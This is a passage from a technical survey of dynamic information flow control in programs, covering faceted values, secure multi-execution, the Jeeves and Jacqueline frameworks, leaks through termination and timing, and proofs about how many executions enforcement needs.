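Suppose Program A runs with a balance of ⟨secret ? 900 : 0⟩. In the cleared view, tmp ends up false and rich true, as in an ordinary run with a balance of 900. In the public view, tmp ends up true and rich false, as in an ordinary run with a balance of 0. With n principals there are 2ⁿ views, so one faceted run simulates 2ⁿ ordinary runs.

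The proof depends mainly on the rule for assignments. If pc matches the view L, an assignment changes memory in that view as an ordinary assignment would; otherwise, memory in that view stays the same. The same is true of longer pieces of code, so one side of a split can never change what the other side's observers see.

Noninterference follows from the projection theorem. Take two memories Σ₁ and Σ₂ that differ only in data an observer with view L may not see, so L(Σ₁) = L(Σ₂). By the theorem, what this observer sees at the end of the faceted run from Σ₁ matches the result of an ordinary run of L(e) from L(Σ₁), and likewise for Σ₂. The two ordinary runs have the same program and starting memory, and the language is deterministic, so they end in the same way and the observer sees no difference. The argument assumes that both faceted runs finish, which makes the guarantee weaker than the one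 Devriese and Piessens proved for SME.

The theorem also implies transparency, again if the runs finish. Cleared observers see what an ordinary run on the real data would produce. The public sees what a run on the public facets would produce, and if the program is noninterfering, this matches the public output of a run on the real data.

Austin and Flanagan point out that the projection property, unlike noninterference, concerns a single run. A runtime mechanism can therefore enforce it exactly, without a stricter rule that would also reject harmless programs.

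### A prototype in Firefox

Austin and Flanagan implemented faceted values in Firefox with Zaphod, a plug-in that runs a page's scripts in Narcissus, a JavaScript interpreter written in JavaScript. They added a function, makePrivate, that turns a value into a faceted one with "undefined" as its public facet. A programmer can choose another public facet with JavaScript's "or" operator. For example, "makePrivate(42) || 0" gives ⟨k ? 42 : 0⟩, because the operator keeps 42 in the private facet and replaces "undefined" with 0 in the public one.

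They tested the prototype on a page with a cross-site scripting hole, which lets an attacker insert code into someone else's website. The page uses a harmless library to hash passwords, and the inserted code wraps the library's hash function to capture the password. The code writes the password into an attribute of the page's title and reads it back to try to remove its label. Then it requests an image from the attacker's server with the password in the file name.

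The prototype treats passwords as private and sends only public facets to other sites, including the attacker's server. The site's own server receives the real password and works as usual. The browser can display only one facet of the page's contents, but the prototype stores them all, so the password keeps its label when code reads it back from the page. The attacker's code still runs. Austin and Flanagan describe their mechanism as an extra layer of defence that reduces the power of such attacks.

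The 2012 prototype stopped the program whenever an exception might leak information. Exceptions are hard to handle because a secret may cause one on only one side of a split. Narala (2015), in *Introducing Faceted Exception Handling for Dynamic Information Flow*, extended the prototype so that the outcome of a computation can have facets, with a value for some observers and an exception for others. In the views where the exception occurred, and only there, the system skips the code after it and runs the exception handler.

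In one of Narala's examples, a card number is ⟨h ? 123456 : 0⟩. The program throws an exception if the number is 0 and otherwise sets p to 2. The exception handler sets p to 1. The number is 0 only in the public view, so p ends up as ⟨h ? 2 : 1⟩ and the program continues. *Multiple Facets for Dynamic Information Flow with Exceptions* (Austin, Schmitz and Flanagan, 2017) covers exceptions in more detail, along with the deliberate release of secrets.

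### What happens as principals are added

Austin and Flanagan also implemented SME in Narcissus and compared the running times on a computer with four cores. Their test program computes eight hashes. With no principals, all eight inputs are public, and each added principal, up to eight, makes one more input private. Sequential SME ran the program for one view at a time, while concurrent SME ran the views in parallel.

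| Principals | Views | Sequential SME | Concurrent SME | Faceted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 274 s | 283 s | 311 s |
| 1 | 2 | 514 s | 284 s | 349 s |
| 2 | 4 | 961 s | 332 s | 387 s |
| 3 | 8 | 1,784 s | 598 s | 422 s |
| 4 | 16 | 3,324 s | 1,094 s | 462 s |
| 5 | 32 | over an hour | 1,982 s | 503 s |
| 8 | 256 | over an hour | over an hour | 614 s |

Tracking facets made the program about 13% slower than sequential SME when there was nothing to protect. Concurrent SME was faster than faceted values for up to two principals, because four cores can run four views at once, but faceted values were faster from three principals on. The time for SME then roughly doubled with each new principal, while the faceted time grew by about 38 seconds.

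The test program's structure explains the steady growth. Without principals, the faceted run computes eight hashes in 311 seconds, or about 39 seconds each. A private input has two facets, so the program hashes it twice. The total is therefore nine hashes with one principal and sixteen with eight. Multiplying these totals by 39 seconds gives the measured times to within about 2%. SME with eight principals would compute eight hashes for each of 256 views, or 2,048 in all.

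The comparison suits faceted values because no hash depends on more than one principal's secret. If the program hashed all eight secrets together, the input could have 256 facets, and the faceted run would have to hash each of them. The test shows that faceted values save a great deal of work when different principals' secrets stay separate, but it does not measure how often that happens in real programs.

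Narala later repeated this test with similar results and added others. In one, the program processed eight texts, and the public facet of each private text was an empty list. As the number of principals rose from zero to eight, the faceted time fell from 83 to 65 seconds. Narala attributes this to empty lists taking little work. That could explain why the time did not rise, but not why it fell, since the run still had to process all eight real texts. Faceted execution was still clearly faster than sequential SME, which needed 3,270 seconds with six principals and did not finish with seven.

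### Choosing the facet at output: Jeeves

In the mechanism described so far, each output channel has a fixed view. Many applications have rules that make the view harder to determine in advance, such as "reviewers may see the author's name once the decision is final". Programmers usually enforce such rules with checks wherever the program displays the data, and a single forgotten check can cause a leak. With facets, the program can compute all versions of a result first and choose between them when it knows who is looking. Programmers can then write the privacy policies in one place and the rest of the program without them, an approach called policy-agnostic programming.

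Jeeves is a programming language for this approach. Its first version represented secrets as symbols and used a constraint solver to work out each output, which limited the use of recursion. Austin, Yang and colleagues, in *Faceted Execution of Policy-Agnostic Programs*, rebuilt it on faceted values. In simplified notation, a Jeeves program might look like this:

```
name = ⟨a ? "Alice" : "Anonymous"⟩
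policy for a: the viewer is Alice
msg  = "Sender is " + name
print msg to Alice        (output: Sender is Alice)
print msg to Bob          (output: Sender is Anonymous)
```

The line that builds msg contains no check, and it produces ⟨a ? "Sender is Alice" : "Sender is Anonymous"⟩. Jeeves evaluates the policy only when the program prints. It collects the policies of all labels that affect the output, sets each label to "high" where the policies allow it and "low" otherwise, and prints the matching facet. Policies can force a label to be low but never high, so a valid assignment always exists, because every label can be set to low.

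This also resolves policies that refer to the data they protect. For example, a program may print a user's name to that same user, where the user's identity is ⟨b ? Alice : nobody⟩ and only Alice may see it. If b is high, Alice's name is shown to Alice. If b is low, the output and its recipient are both the placeholder user "nobody". Both outcomes satisfy the policy, and Jeeves sets b to high so that Alice sees her name.

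Explicit facets also let the system discard distinctions that do not matter. Austin and colleagues give the example of a function that counts the patients of a doctor called Erica. The database has three patients, and the doctor's name is secret in each record. Erica treats the first patient and Fred treats the other two. For Fred's patients, the comparison with "Erica" is false in both facets, so Jeeves can store a plain "false". Only the first record affects the count, which is ⟨e ? 1 : 0⟩ rather than a tree with eight leaves.

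Austin and colleagues proved policy compliance in addition to noninterference. Suppose two programs differ only in the private facet of some value, and the policy does not allow the recipient to see that facet. Policy compliance means that the two programs have the same possible outputs, sent to the same recipients. The recipients must match because a program could otherwise reveal a secret through its choice of recipient.

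They also built a conference management system, JConf, in Jeeves. Policy code makes up 128 of its 2,865 lines. Switching from double-blind to single-blind review only requires changing the policies for a few fields, and the same code displays a paper to its author, a reviewer or a committee member. However, requests took on the order of seconds, and most of that time went into carrying faceted values through the program.

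### Facets in a database: Jacqueline

Jeeves's guarantees no longer hold once data leaves the program for an ordinary database. JConf used its database only for storage and ran all its queries in Jeeves, which would be too slow for large amounts of data. *Precise, Dynamic Information Flow for Database-Backed Applications* (Yang, Hance and colleagues, 2015) extended the approach to databases with Jacqueline, a web framework based on Python's Django.

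Their example is a calendar in which Alice and Bob plan a surprise party for Carol at Schloss Dagstuhl. Only guests may see the event's name and location. The programmer writes this policy once, next to the definition of an event, as a function that looks up the viewer in the guest list. Jacqueline then stores each facet of the event as a separate row in an ordinary database table:

| Name | Location | Event number | Facet |
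|---|---|---|---|
| Carol's surprise party | Schloss Dagstuhl | 1 | k = true |
| Private event | Undisclosed location | 1 | k = false |

If the program searches for all events at Schloss Dagstuhl, the database returns only the first row. The last column marks this row as part of the private facet, so Jacqueline turns the answer into ⟨k ? [the party] : [ ]⟩. A guest gets a list with one event, and everyone else gets an empty list, so a search by location does not reveal the party. Sorting and combining tables work the same way, without any change to the database software. Programs have to do counting and summing outside the database, because the database would count the party twice.

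Jacqueline treats writes like assignments inside a branch. If the program adds a note to every event at Schloss Dagstuhl, only the private facet of the party receives the note. When it produces output, the framework checks the current guest list.

Yang and colleagues wrote the same conference management system in Jacqueline and in plain Django, where they had to put the checks in by hand. They filled both with up to 1,024 papers or users and measured how long it took to load a page:

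| Page, with 1,024 entries stored | Jacqueline | Django |
|---|---|---|
| List of all papers | 10.7 s | 6.1 s |
| List of all users | 2.3 s | 1.5 s |
| One paper | 0.161 s | 0.173 s |
| One user | 0.163 s | 0.159 s |

Jacqueline was slowest relative to Django when showing the list of papers, which took about 1.75 times as long, because Jacqueline fetches both versions of every row before it applies the policies. The difference was negligible for single pages. Jacqueline was slightly faster at showing one paper, because the Django version went through the data a second time to apply its checks.

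These times depend on a shortcut called early pruning. The viewer of a web page is usually the logged-in user, so Jacqueline can determine at the start of a request which facets that user may see and drop the others. Without early pruning, a page in a course management system that listed courses and their instructors took 0.4 seconds for four courses and 64 seconds for eight, when the system began to run out of memory. With early pruning, it took 0.2 seconds for eight courses and 6.2 seconds for 1,024. The low overhead is therefore mostly that of a run for one known viewer, and does not show that a program can carry many facets to the end of a computation without slowing down much.

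Programmers have less code to check with Jacqueline than with Django. The policies took 106 lines in Jacqueline and 130 in Django, but Jacqueline keeps them all in one file of about 200 lines, whereas an auditor of the Django version would have to read 575 lines to be sure that no check is missing. Yang and colleagues assume that the users may be hostile but the programmer is not. Secret values are in the program's memory, and they are protected only if the code accesses them through Jacqueline's own functions. SME, by contrast, can confine a script that an attacker wrote.

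### Facets as a library

The Firefox prototype required a modified JavaScript interpreter, but later projects tried to add facets to existing languages through ordinary libraries. The Haskell library by Austin and colleagues relies on Haskell's types, which distinguish plain values from actions such as writing to a file. Choosing between two actions based on a secret produces a faceted action, which Haskell cannot run directly. The programmer has to pass it to a function called "branch", which runs both sides with the right pc. The types therefore keep the programmer from overlooking a hidden flow through the program's control structure.

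The Haskell library also corrects an inconvenience in the original rules for input, under which only observers whose view exactly equals a file's view see the data that the program reads from it, so an observer cleared for secrets would see ⊥ in place of a public input. The library makes the data visible to everyone with at least the file's clearance, as SME does when higher runs reuse the inputs of lower ones. In *Faceted Dynamic Information Flow via Control and Data Monads* (2016), Schmitz, Rhodes and colleagues developed the library further and used it to write an interpreter for a small language.

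In *RACETS*, Micinski, Wang and Gilray (2016) chose the language Racket because its macros let a library redefine basic operations such as function calls and assignments. Programmers can then write normal-looking code that works on faceted values. The paper demonstrates this with Battleship, a game in which two players hide their ships from each other. The function that checks a guess against a player's board contains no security code, although the board is secret. The prototype covers only part of Racket; for example, it supports "if" but not the related form "cond".

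In this version of Battleship, the public facet of Alice's board is a special value that makes the program fail if Bob tries to look at it. A mistake in a policy may therefore appear only when the program crashes during a game. In *Abstracting Faceted Execution*, Micinski, Darais and Gilray criticize faceted execution for such late failures and for its considerable runtime overhead. They propose analyzing the program before it runs. For Battleship, their analysis shows that the program looks at private facets only on behalf of players who are allowed to see them. A compiler could then leave out the public facets and the code for handling them. Where the analysis cannot show that this holds, the program would keep its facets and run as before.

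## What the guarantees say about termination, timing and output order

The short proofs for SME assumed that the program always terminates, and the projection theorem for faceted values covers only faceted runs that finish. Real programs can loop forever, and an observer may learn something when an expected output never arrives. Two small programs that print public output, adapted from Algehed and Flanagan, show the problem.

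```
Program C
1  if a secret is present:     loop forever
2  print "done"

Program D
1  if no secret is present:    loop forever
2  print "done"
```

Programs C and D are both noninterfering under the definition used so far, because it compares only runs that finish, and every run that finishes prints the same word. But Program C prints "done" only if there is no secret, and Program D prints it only if there is one.

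Here the observer learns a single bit. A program can leak more by printing 1, 2, 3 and so on, then looping forever once it reaches the secret number. Kashyap, Wiedermann and Hardekopf noted in *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* (2011) that such leaks can carry any amount of information, but that the time they need grows exponentially with the amount.

### The two programs under SME

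The table compares normal executions with the two runs under SME:

| | No secret | Secret present |
|---|---|---|
| Program C, normal execution | prints "done" | loops |
| Program C, low run | finishes | finishes |
| Program C, high run | finishes | loops |
| Program D, normal execution | loops | prints "done" |
| Program D, low run | loops | loops |
| Program D, high run | loops | finishes |

The low run of Program D always loops, so "done" never appears, even if there is a secret. SME has changed the behavior of a program that counted as noninterfering.

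Whether Program C leaks depends on when the mechanism releases its outputs. The formula for ME takes the union of the outputs of all runs, which exists only once every run has finished. If there is a secret, the high run loops and nothing comes out, just as in a normal execution. Devriese and Piessens's version executes the low run first and releases each output immediately. This removes the leak because "Done" appears whether or not there is a secret, and any looping in the high run happens only afterwards, with no public effect.

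If the low run receives a default value instead of no input, the default determines whether that run finishes. Suppose Program D loops forever unless the secret equals 1. Whatever the real secret is, the low run prints "done" if the default is 1 and loops forever if it is 0.

### Four termination criteria

Algehed and Flanagan sort programs by how their termination depends on their inputs. From weakest to strongest, the criteria for a program p are:

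- **Termination-insensitive (TI):** no requirement, so every program qualifies.
- **Monotonically terminating (MT):** if p finishes on x, it also finishes on x↓ℓ for every level ℓ. In other words, removing hidden inputs never makes p loop.
- **Termination-sensitive (TS):** for every level ℓ and all inputs x and y with x↓ℓ = y↓ℓ, p finishes on x if and only if it finishes on y.
- **Total:** p finishes on every input.

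Program C is MT but not TS, and Program D is only TI. A program that loops forever only when a public item is missing is TS but not total.

A program is TI-secure, MT-secure and so on if it is noninterfering and meets the corresponding criterion. Soundness and transparency therefore come in four versions each. A mechanism is MT-secure if every program is MT-secure when run under it. It is MT-transparent if it preserves the behavior of every program that is MT-secure without it. A stronger criterion strengthens the security guarantee but weakens the transparency guarantee, because the mechanism has to preserve the behavior of fewer programs.

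Algehed and Flanagan introduce the MT criterion, which fits SME exactly. ME runs p on x↓ℓ for every level ℓ, so it can preserve a terminating run of p only if all these other runs terminate too. Algehed and Flanagan prove that ME is both MT-secure and MT-transparent. They consider MT-transparency more useful than MT-security. Program C shows why, since it is MT-secure even though its termination reveals whether a secret exists.

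### Which guarantees can go together

Algehed and Flanagan collected the known results on which kind of security a mechanism can combine with which kind of transparency:

| | Total-transparent | TS-transparent | MT-transparent | TI-transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TI-secure** | possible | possible | possible | possible, but very slow |
| **MT-secure** | possible | possible | possible (ME) | contradictory |
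| **TS-secure** | impossible | impossible | contradictory | contradictory |
| **Total-secure** | impossible | contradictory | contradictory | contradictory |

The contradictory pairs of guarantees require a mechanism both to change a program and to leave it unchanged. For example, Program D is TI-secure but not MT-secure, so a TI-transparent mechanism must preserve it, while an MT-secure mechanism must change it.

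The pairs marked "impossible" have no such obvious conflict. A mechanism that is TS-secure and TS-transparent would only have to preserve programs that are already TS-secure. Ngo, Piessens and Rezk (2018), in *Impossibility of Precise and Sound Termination-Sensitive Security Enforcements*, proved that no such mechanism exists. According to Algehed and Flanagan, the proof also rules out a TS-secure mechanism that need only preserve total programs. The entry for total security is therefore also "impossible", because a total-secure mechanism is also TS-secure.

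A program that simulates the mechanism on itself shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose that a mechanism E is TS-secure and preserves all total, noninterfering programs. Define a program Q whose only input is an optional secret number n:

1. If there is no secret, Q finishes without output.
2. If the secret is n, Q simulates E[Q] on the empty input for n steps. If the simulation has not finished by then, Q finishes without output.
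3. If the simulation has finished, Q runs E[Q] on the secret n to the end and then outputs something different at the secret level. It outputs a secret 1, or nothing if E[Q] produced exactly a secret 1.

(Q needs its own source code for this, which a standard theorem of computability theory allows.) There are two cases:

- **E[Q] loops on the empty input.** The simulation then never finishes, so Q finishes without output on every input. Q is total and noninterfering, so E[Q] should also finish on the empty input, but it loops.
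- **E[Q] finishes on the empty input.** The empty input and a secret n look the same to the public, so E[Q] must finish for every n, because E is TS-secure. Q therefore always finishes too. It never outputs anything public, so it is again total and noninterfering, and E should preserve it. But if n is large enough, Q and E[Q] give different outputs.

Both cases contradict the assumptions, so E cannot exist. If the mechanism finished for one secret, it would have to finish for every secret, even though the program may do more work for other secrets.

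The argument is about whether the whole execution ends. Devriese and Piessens's SME can still hide termination from an observer who sees only public outputs. When Program C runs with a secret, this observer receives "done" even though the high run loops forever. An observer who can also check whether the process is still running would notice the difference.

### Searching for an input on which the program finishes

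It was an open question whether a mechanism could be both TI-secure and TI-transparent. ME fails on Program D because the low run has no secret and therefore loops. Algehed and Flanagan solve this with a mechanism called "multi-execution search for termination" (MEST), which looks for a substitute input on which the run does finish:

1. Run p on the real input x. If p loops, MEST loops as well.
2. For each level ℓ, go through all inputs that look the same as x at ℓ, with every possible choice of hidden data, in a fixed order.
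3. Run p on these inputs in alternation, a few steps at a time, and choose the first run that finishes.
4. Keep the chosen run's outputs for level ℓ.

The alternation is necessary because p may loop forever on the first input in the list, and no general method can detect this in advance. The search always succeeds because the real input x is on the list.

MEST is sound because the search at level ℓ depends only on the program and the data visible at ℓ, so two inputs that look alike at ℓ lead to the same substitute and hence to the same outputs. It is transparent because the substitute and the input x look alike at ℓ, so a noninterfering program gives the same outputs at ℓ for both.

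Under MEST, Program D behaves as it does when run normally. If there is a secret, the low search tries the input without a secret, on which the program loops, and also tries inputs with invented secrets. On one of these invented secrets, the program finishes and prints "done". If there is no secret, MEST loops in step 1. An observer can therefore still tell whether a secret exists, which TI-security permits.

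MEST answers the question in theory but is hardly usable, because it may need a separate search for each of exponentially many levels, and each search may alternate between exponentially many runs. Algehed and Flanagan call the result somewhat unsatisfactory.

### What the scheduler reveals through timing

An observer with a clock can learn about secret inputs from when an output appears, even if every run finishes. Under secure multi-execution (SME), whether this is possible depends largely on the scheduler.

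Kashyap and colleagues distinguish a weaker protection, in which time is counted in program steps, from a stronger one, in which it is real time and so also depends on the state of the machine. For example, two branches may have the same number of steps but read different variables, and one will be faster if its variable is already in the processor's cache. The stronger protection also covers the case where a high run uses up the memory and makes a low run crash.

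They compared five schedulers. In this table, "steps" and "real time" stand for the two strengths, and "none" means that the scheduler guarantees only termination-insensitive noninterference:

| Scheduler | Protection between ordered levels | Protection between unrelated levels | Can a looping low run block higher runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential-1: advance the lowest run that is ready | steps | none | yes |
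| Sequential-2: finish the lowest run before starting the next | real time | none | yes |
| Multiplex-1: take turns among the runs that are ready | none | none | no |
| Multiplex-2: take turns among all runs, including finished ones | steps | steps | no |
| Lattice-based: start a run once all lower runs have finished, with a fixed number of turns | real time | steps | yes |

Sequential-1 lets a high run execute while a low run is waiting, for instance during a pause. The high run can then change the cache's contents, which affects the speed of the low run when it resumes. Under Sequential-2, nothing runs while the low run waits.

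Under Multiplex-1, a low run speeds up when a high run finishes and stops taking turns, so the low run's speed reveals how long the high run took. Multiplex-2 avoids this by still giving the finished run its turns, which go unused. Kashyap and colleagues' lattice-based scheduler uses a fixed number of turns for the same reason, but lets higher runs use some of the turns that lower runs no longer need.

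Devriese and Piessens's scheduler amounts to Sequential-2. Kashyap and colleagues found that its protection between ordered levels is stronger than Devriese and Piessens had claimed, but that their claim is false for unrelated levels such as {Alice} and {Bob}. The scheduler has to put these two in some order, although neither may learn anything about the other. An example from Rafnsson and Sabelfeld (2013), in *Secure Multi-Execution: Fine-grained, Declassification-aware, and Transparent*, shows the leak:

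```
1  read a number from Alice
2  count down from that number to 0
3  send 1 to Bob
```

With a default of 0, Bob's run has nothing to count and could send the 1 immediately. If Alice's run goes first, however, Bob has to wait while her run counts down from the real number. Putting Bob's run first solves the problem for this program, but Rafnsson and Sabelfeld also give a program that reads from Alice, writes to Bob, reads from Bob and then writes to Alice. Neither order is safe there, because a missing input from one person can hold up the other's output.

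Kashyap and colleagues also examined the parallel version of SME that Devriese and Piessens had tested but not proved secure. If the runs share one processor, the parallel version is equivalent to Multiplex-1 and gives no timing protection. If each run has its own core, as Devriese and Piessens intended, it is equivalent to Multiplex-2 and protects timing only when time is measured in steps.

In a web browser, doing the low run first is not enough to prevent timing leaks, even with two levels. A page reacts to events such as clicks and timers, and the browser cannot run the low reaction to an event that has not happened yet. FlowFox, a version of Firefox with SME, therefore runs low before high for each event. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld point out that a script can schedule a low reaction to happen after the high run of the main code. The low reaction can then measure how long the high run took.

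Their own version of SME lets the runs alternate. They prove that it protects timing, measured in steps, at all levels under any deterministic scheduler that keeps giving every run its turn. As in Multiplex-2, finished runs keep their turns. A run waiting for an input also lets the others continue, so a missing input from Alice no longer delays Bob's output.

### Keeping outputs in order

SME can also change the relative order of outputs at different levels, which may break a noninterfering program. Suppose the program writes an entry to a private log and then sends a public request that relies on the entry. If the low run executes first, the request goes out before the entry exists.

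Faceted values mostly avoid this because there is only one run. But inside a branch on a secret, the private side runs before the public side. If both branches write first to a public file and then to a private one, the private write happens first.

Two papers from 2013 restore the original output order for SME. Zanarini, Jaskelioff and Russo, in *Precise Enforcement of Confidentiality for Reactive Systems*, propose a scheduler that makes the separate runs follow the original program's order of outputs. They use it to build a multi-execution monitor, which raises an alarm only for actions that violate noninterference. As Rafnsson and Sabelfeld describe it, the monitor blocks the execution when it detects a deviation from the original program. It therefore combines the exactness of SME with the visible failures of a label-checking monitor. Because stopping can itself reveal information, the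 monitor's guarantee excludes leaks through whether the program continues.

Rafnsson and Sabelfeld make the two runs wait for each other at each public input or output. The high run pauses at a public output until the low run gets there, but the low run waits for only a limited number of steps. If their outputs match, the system releases the output and preserves the original order. If they differ, the system releases the low run's version and records an attack.

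The record contains two inputs that look the same to the public but produce different public outputs, which proves the original program leaks. This addresses a weakness of ordinary SME, which silently changes the behavior of leaking programs.

The time limit can cause false alarms. One of Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's example programs reads a secret number, subtracts 1 until it reaches 0, and then outputs a public 0. With a default of 0 and a limit of 100 steps, a secret of 5 causes no alarm. A secret of −1 makes the high run loop forever, and the system correctly reports a leak. A secret of 500 also triggers a report, but only because the high run exceeds the limit.

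The waiting creates a timing leak, because when the public output happens now depends on the high run. This is hard to avoid if a public output follows a secret computation in the original program. Preserving the order means delaying the output until the computation ends, and how long the computation takes may be secret. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld suggest adding a separate mechanism to limit how much the delays can reveal.

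### How the mechanisms compare

Faceted values protect termination less well than SME does when its low run goes first. In Program C, the private side of the branch loops, so the single run never prints "done" for the public. *A Better Facet of Dynamic Information Flow Control* (Ngo, Bielova and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar example. It extends faceted values to any finite set of levels and proves that, for every program and input, the extended mechanism gives the same final result as a version of SME that delivers its results only when all runs have finished.

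Ngo, Bielova and colleagues also propose a version that prevents leaks through termination. It evaluates each conditional with facets for a limited time. If the evaluation has not finished by then, the system runs that conditional under SME instead, with the low run first. They prove that this version gives the same security guarantees as SME with the same scheduler.

Label-checking monitors can be worse than faceted values because some of them create new leaks. No-sensitive-upgrade stops Program B if the balance is 900 but not if it is 100, so an observer can learn something about the balance from a program that reveals nothing without the monitor. The usual definition of soundness does not cover this leak.

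*A Taxonomy of Information Flow Monitors* (Bielova and Rezk, 2016) introduced a stricter property, "termination-aware noninterference", to capture the difference. If the original program finishes on a set of inputs that look the same to the public, the mechanism must either give the same public output for all of them or finish on none of them. Hybrid monitors, faceted values and SME satisfy this property, but no-sensitive-upgrade and permissive-upgrade do not. The hybrid monitor satisfies it because it replaces a forbidden output with a default value whatever the secret is.

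Bielova and Rezk also criticize comparisons that only count how many runs a monitor leaves unchanged. No-sensitive-upgrade leaves Program A's run unchanged when the balance is 100, even though the missing email reveals that the balance is at most 500. They therefore count unchanged secure runs separately from unchanged insecure ones. On secure runs, the only ranking that holds among the five mechanisms is the one Austin and Flanagan had already proved, which puts faceted values ahead of permissive-upgrade and permissive-upgrade ahead of no-sensitive-upgrade. SME, for example, can fail on programs like Program D that the others run correctly.

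On one point, the two papers seem to disagree. In Bielova and Rezk's model, faceted values change the result of a program that sets a variable to the same value in both branches of a secret condition. The reason is that the public facet of the secret is ⊥ in their model, so the public view misses the assignment in either branch. With an ordinary default value such as 0, the result is correct. The equivalence proved by Ngo, Bielova and colleagues uses ordinary defaults, and so does this table:

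| Mechanism | Sound if termination is ignored | Hides termination from public observers | Can add a termination leak | Noninterfering programs it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-sensitive-upgrade | yes | no | yes | some |
| Permissive-upgrade | yes | no | yes | some |
| Hybrid monitor | yes | no | no | some |
| Faceted values | yes | no | no | those that finish in every view |
| SME, low run first | yes | yes | no | those whose termination does not depend on secrets, though the order of outputs may change |
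| MEST | yes | no | no | all |

Most tools ignore leaks through termination. Ngo, Bielova and colleagues give Jif, a security-typed version of Java, and JSFlow, a monitor for JavaScript, as examples. They name two Haskell libraries, LIO and MAC, as exceptions.

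## How many executions are needed, and whether the cost can be avoided

Running the program once per security level takes a lot of computation if every set of principals is a level. It is impossible if new users can join at any time, because the number of levels isn't fixed. But many of the runs are redundant. If an input contains only Alice's data, an observer cleared only for Bob's data sees the same thing as the public, so one run can serve both.

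### Counting the distinct views

Algehed and Flanagan use this fact in a version of multi-execution that runs the program once for each distinct view of the input. To find the views, it takes the set S of labels in the input and forms the join of every selection from S, including the empty selection, whose join is the public level:

C(S) = { ⊔S′ | S′ ⊆ S }

Every level has the same view of the input as the highest join in C(S) that may flow to it. Different joins have different views, because each is the join of exactly the input labels that may flow to it. The number of runs therefore equals the number of distinct joins.

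The mechanism also has to decide which run supplies an output at a level that has no run of its own. Suppose a program adds up Alice's and Bob's numbers and labels the total {Alice, Bob}. If the input contains a 1 from Alice and a 2 from Charlie, there are four runs:

| Run for | Numbers it receives | Total, labelled {Alice, Bob} |
|---|---|---|
| the public | none | 0 |
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Charlie | 2 | 0 |
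| Alice and Charlie | 1 and 2 | 1 |

The highest of these levels that may flow to {Alice, Bob} is {Alice}. The mechanism keeps the total from Alice's run, which is the correct answer.

The number of joins depends on how the levels combine. Algehed and Flanagan (2021) compare several arrangements. In a flat one, any combination of different principals has the top level, so the only possible joins are the public level, the n principals and the top. At the other extreme, every subset of the principals is a separate level. A compromise keeps separate levels for groups of up to k principals and assigns the top level to all larger groups.

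| Arrangement of levels | Most runs, 3 labels in the input | Most runs, 10 labels | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single chain above the public level | 4 | 11 | n + 1 |
| Flat | 5 | 12 | n + 2 |
| Groups of up to two principals | 8 | 57 | like n² |
| Every subset | 8 | 1,024 | 2ⁿ |

The arrangements that need fewer executions are less precise. In the flat arrangement, a figure computed from Alice's and Bob's data has the same level as one computed from everyone's, so a person cleared for only Alice's and Bob's data can no longer read it. This doesn't affect some applications, such as the cloud services Algehed and Flanagan cite, which isolate their users from each other and never need a level for a particular group of them. But a web page that may combine data from any selection of sites needs a level for every subset of those sites.

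Structure within an organisation can also reduce the number of runs. If ten principals belong to two departments of five, and data from different departments combine only at the top, 64 runs are enough. Tracking secrecy and integrity together increases the number, because each secrecy level can occur with each integrity level, so two levels of each require four runs.

With only two levels, public and secret, as in Devriese and Piessens's experiments, the program runs at most twice, however much data it reads. Algehed and Flanagan accept that multi-execution can be practical when there are few levels and cite the browser FlowFox as an example.

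### Why black-box enforcement needs exponentially many runs

In 2020, Algehed and Flanagan proved that no black-box mechanism can work efficiently with fewer runs for every arrangement of levels, even if it chooses each run based on the results so far.

The theorem needs a fair definition of efficiency, because multi-execution can make a leaking program produce far more output than it normally would. For example, suppose a program counts all its inputs and labels the count with the join of their labels. Given one item from each of ten principals, it normally outputs a single number. Under multi-execution it outputs 1,024 numbers, one at each level, and any implementation with the same results must write them all. Algehed and Flanagan therefore call a mechanism efficient if it takes polynomial time on noninterfering programs that themselves take polynomial time. Their definition sets no time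 limit for programs that leak.

A black-box mechanism picks an input, runs the program on it, checks the output, and then either picks another input or returns the final result. Because it has to work with any set of levels, it has no built-in labels. It can use only the labels in the real input and in the outputs so far, along with their joins.

**Theorem.** No black-box mechanism is sound, transparent and efficient for every arrangement of levels.

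Suppose such a mechanism E exists. Let the levels be sets of principals, with an unlimited supply of principals, and let the "full input" contain one item from each of n principals. The proof uses three programs, two of which refer to a group T of these principals that the first step will choose:

- **empty** never outputs anything.
- **greater** outputs a 1 labelled T if the input contains the item of every member of T.
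- **equal** outputs a 1 labelled T if the input contains the item of every member of T and no data from anyone else.

The programs "empty" and "greater" are noninterfering, because their output at level T depends only on data from T. The program "equal" leaks, because members of T can see the 1 disappear when an outsider adds an item.

1. **Choose T.** Run E on "empty" with the full input. Because "empty" is noninterfering, E makes only polynomially many tests. Each test input contains the data of one particular set of principals, but there are 2ⁿ possible sets. A mechanism that makes n² tests, for instance, makes 100 of them for ten principals, against 1,024 sets. If n is large enough, there is a group T, smaller than the whole, that matches none of the tests.
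2. **Run E on "equal" with the full input.** On every input that E tried in the first step, "equal" outputs nothing, just like "empty". E therefore makes the same tests, gets the same answers and reaches the same result. By transparency, that result is no output.
3. **Run E on "equal" with only T's items.** E now knows no labels from outside T, so it can't build a test input with an outsider's data. On all the inputs it can build, "equal" and "greater" behave alike. E must therefore give the same result as for "greater", which by transparency is a 1 labelled T.
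4. **Compare the two results.** An observer cleared for T sees the same items in both inputs but sees the 1 only in the second case. The program "equal" leaks even under E, so E is not sound.

This counting argument does not rely on unproved assumptions about the difficulty of other problems, such as P ≠ NP. It also uses the weakest requirements from the previous section, which allow E to leak through termination and require it to preserve only noninterfering programs that always finish. The theorem therefore also rules out efficient black-box mechanisms with stronger guarantees.

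The theorem is about the worst case over an unlimited range of levels, so it does not conflict with the 12 runs that ten principals need in a flat arrangement. It covers programs that take all their input at the start. Algehed and Flanagan see no reason to expect interactive programs to be easier, because a mechanism must then act before it has received all the input.

The proof does not apply to a mechanism that reads the program's code, since such a mechanism could distinguish "equal" from "empty" without finding the one input on which they differ. Faceted values benefit from this kind of access, which is why they needed much less work than SME in Austin and Flanagan's hashing test.

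### What a faster mechanism would have to solve

Reading the code might allow a transparent mechanism that has nothing to do with multiple runs. Algehed and Flanagan proved that its speed would carry over to multi-execution anyway. Let E be any sound mechanism that preserves the noninterfering programs which multi-execution preserves. The following procedure turns E into a way of choosing runs:

1. Run E[p] on the input x and note which labels appear on its outputs.
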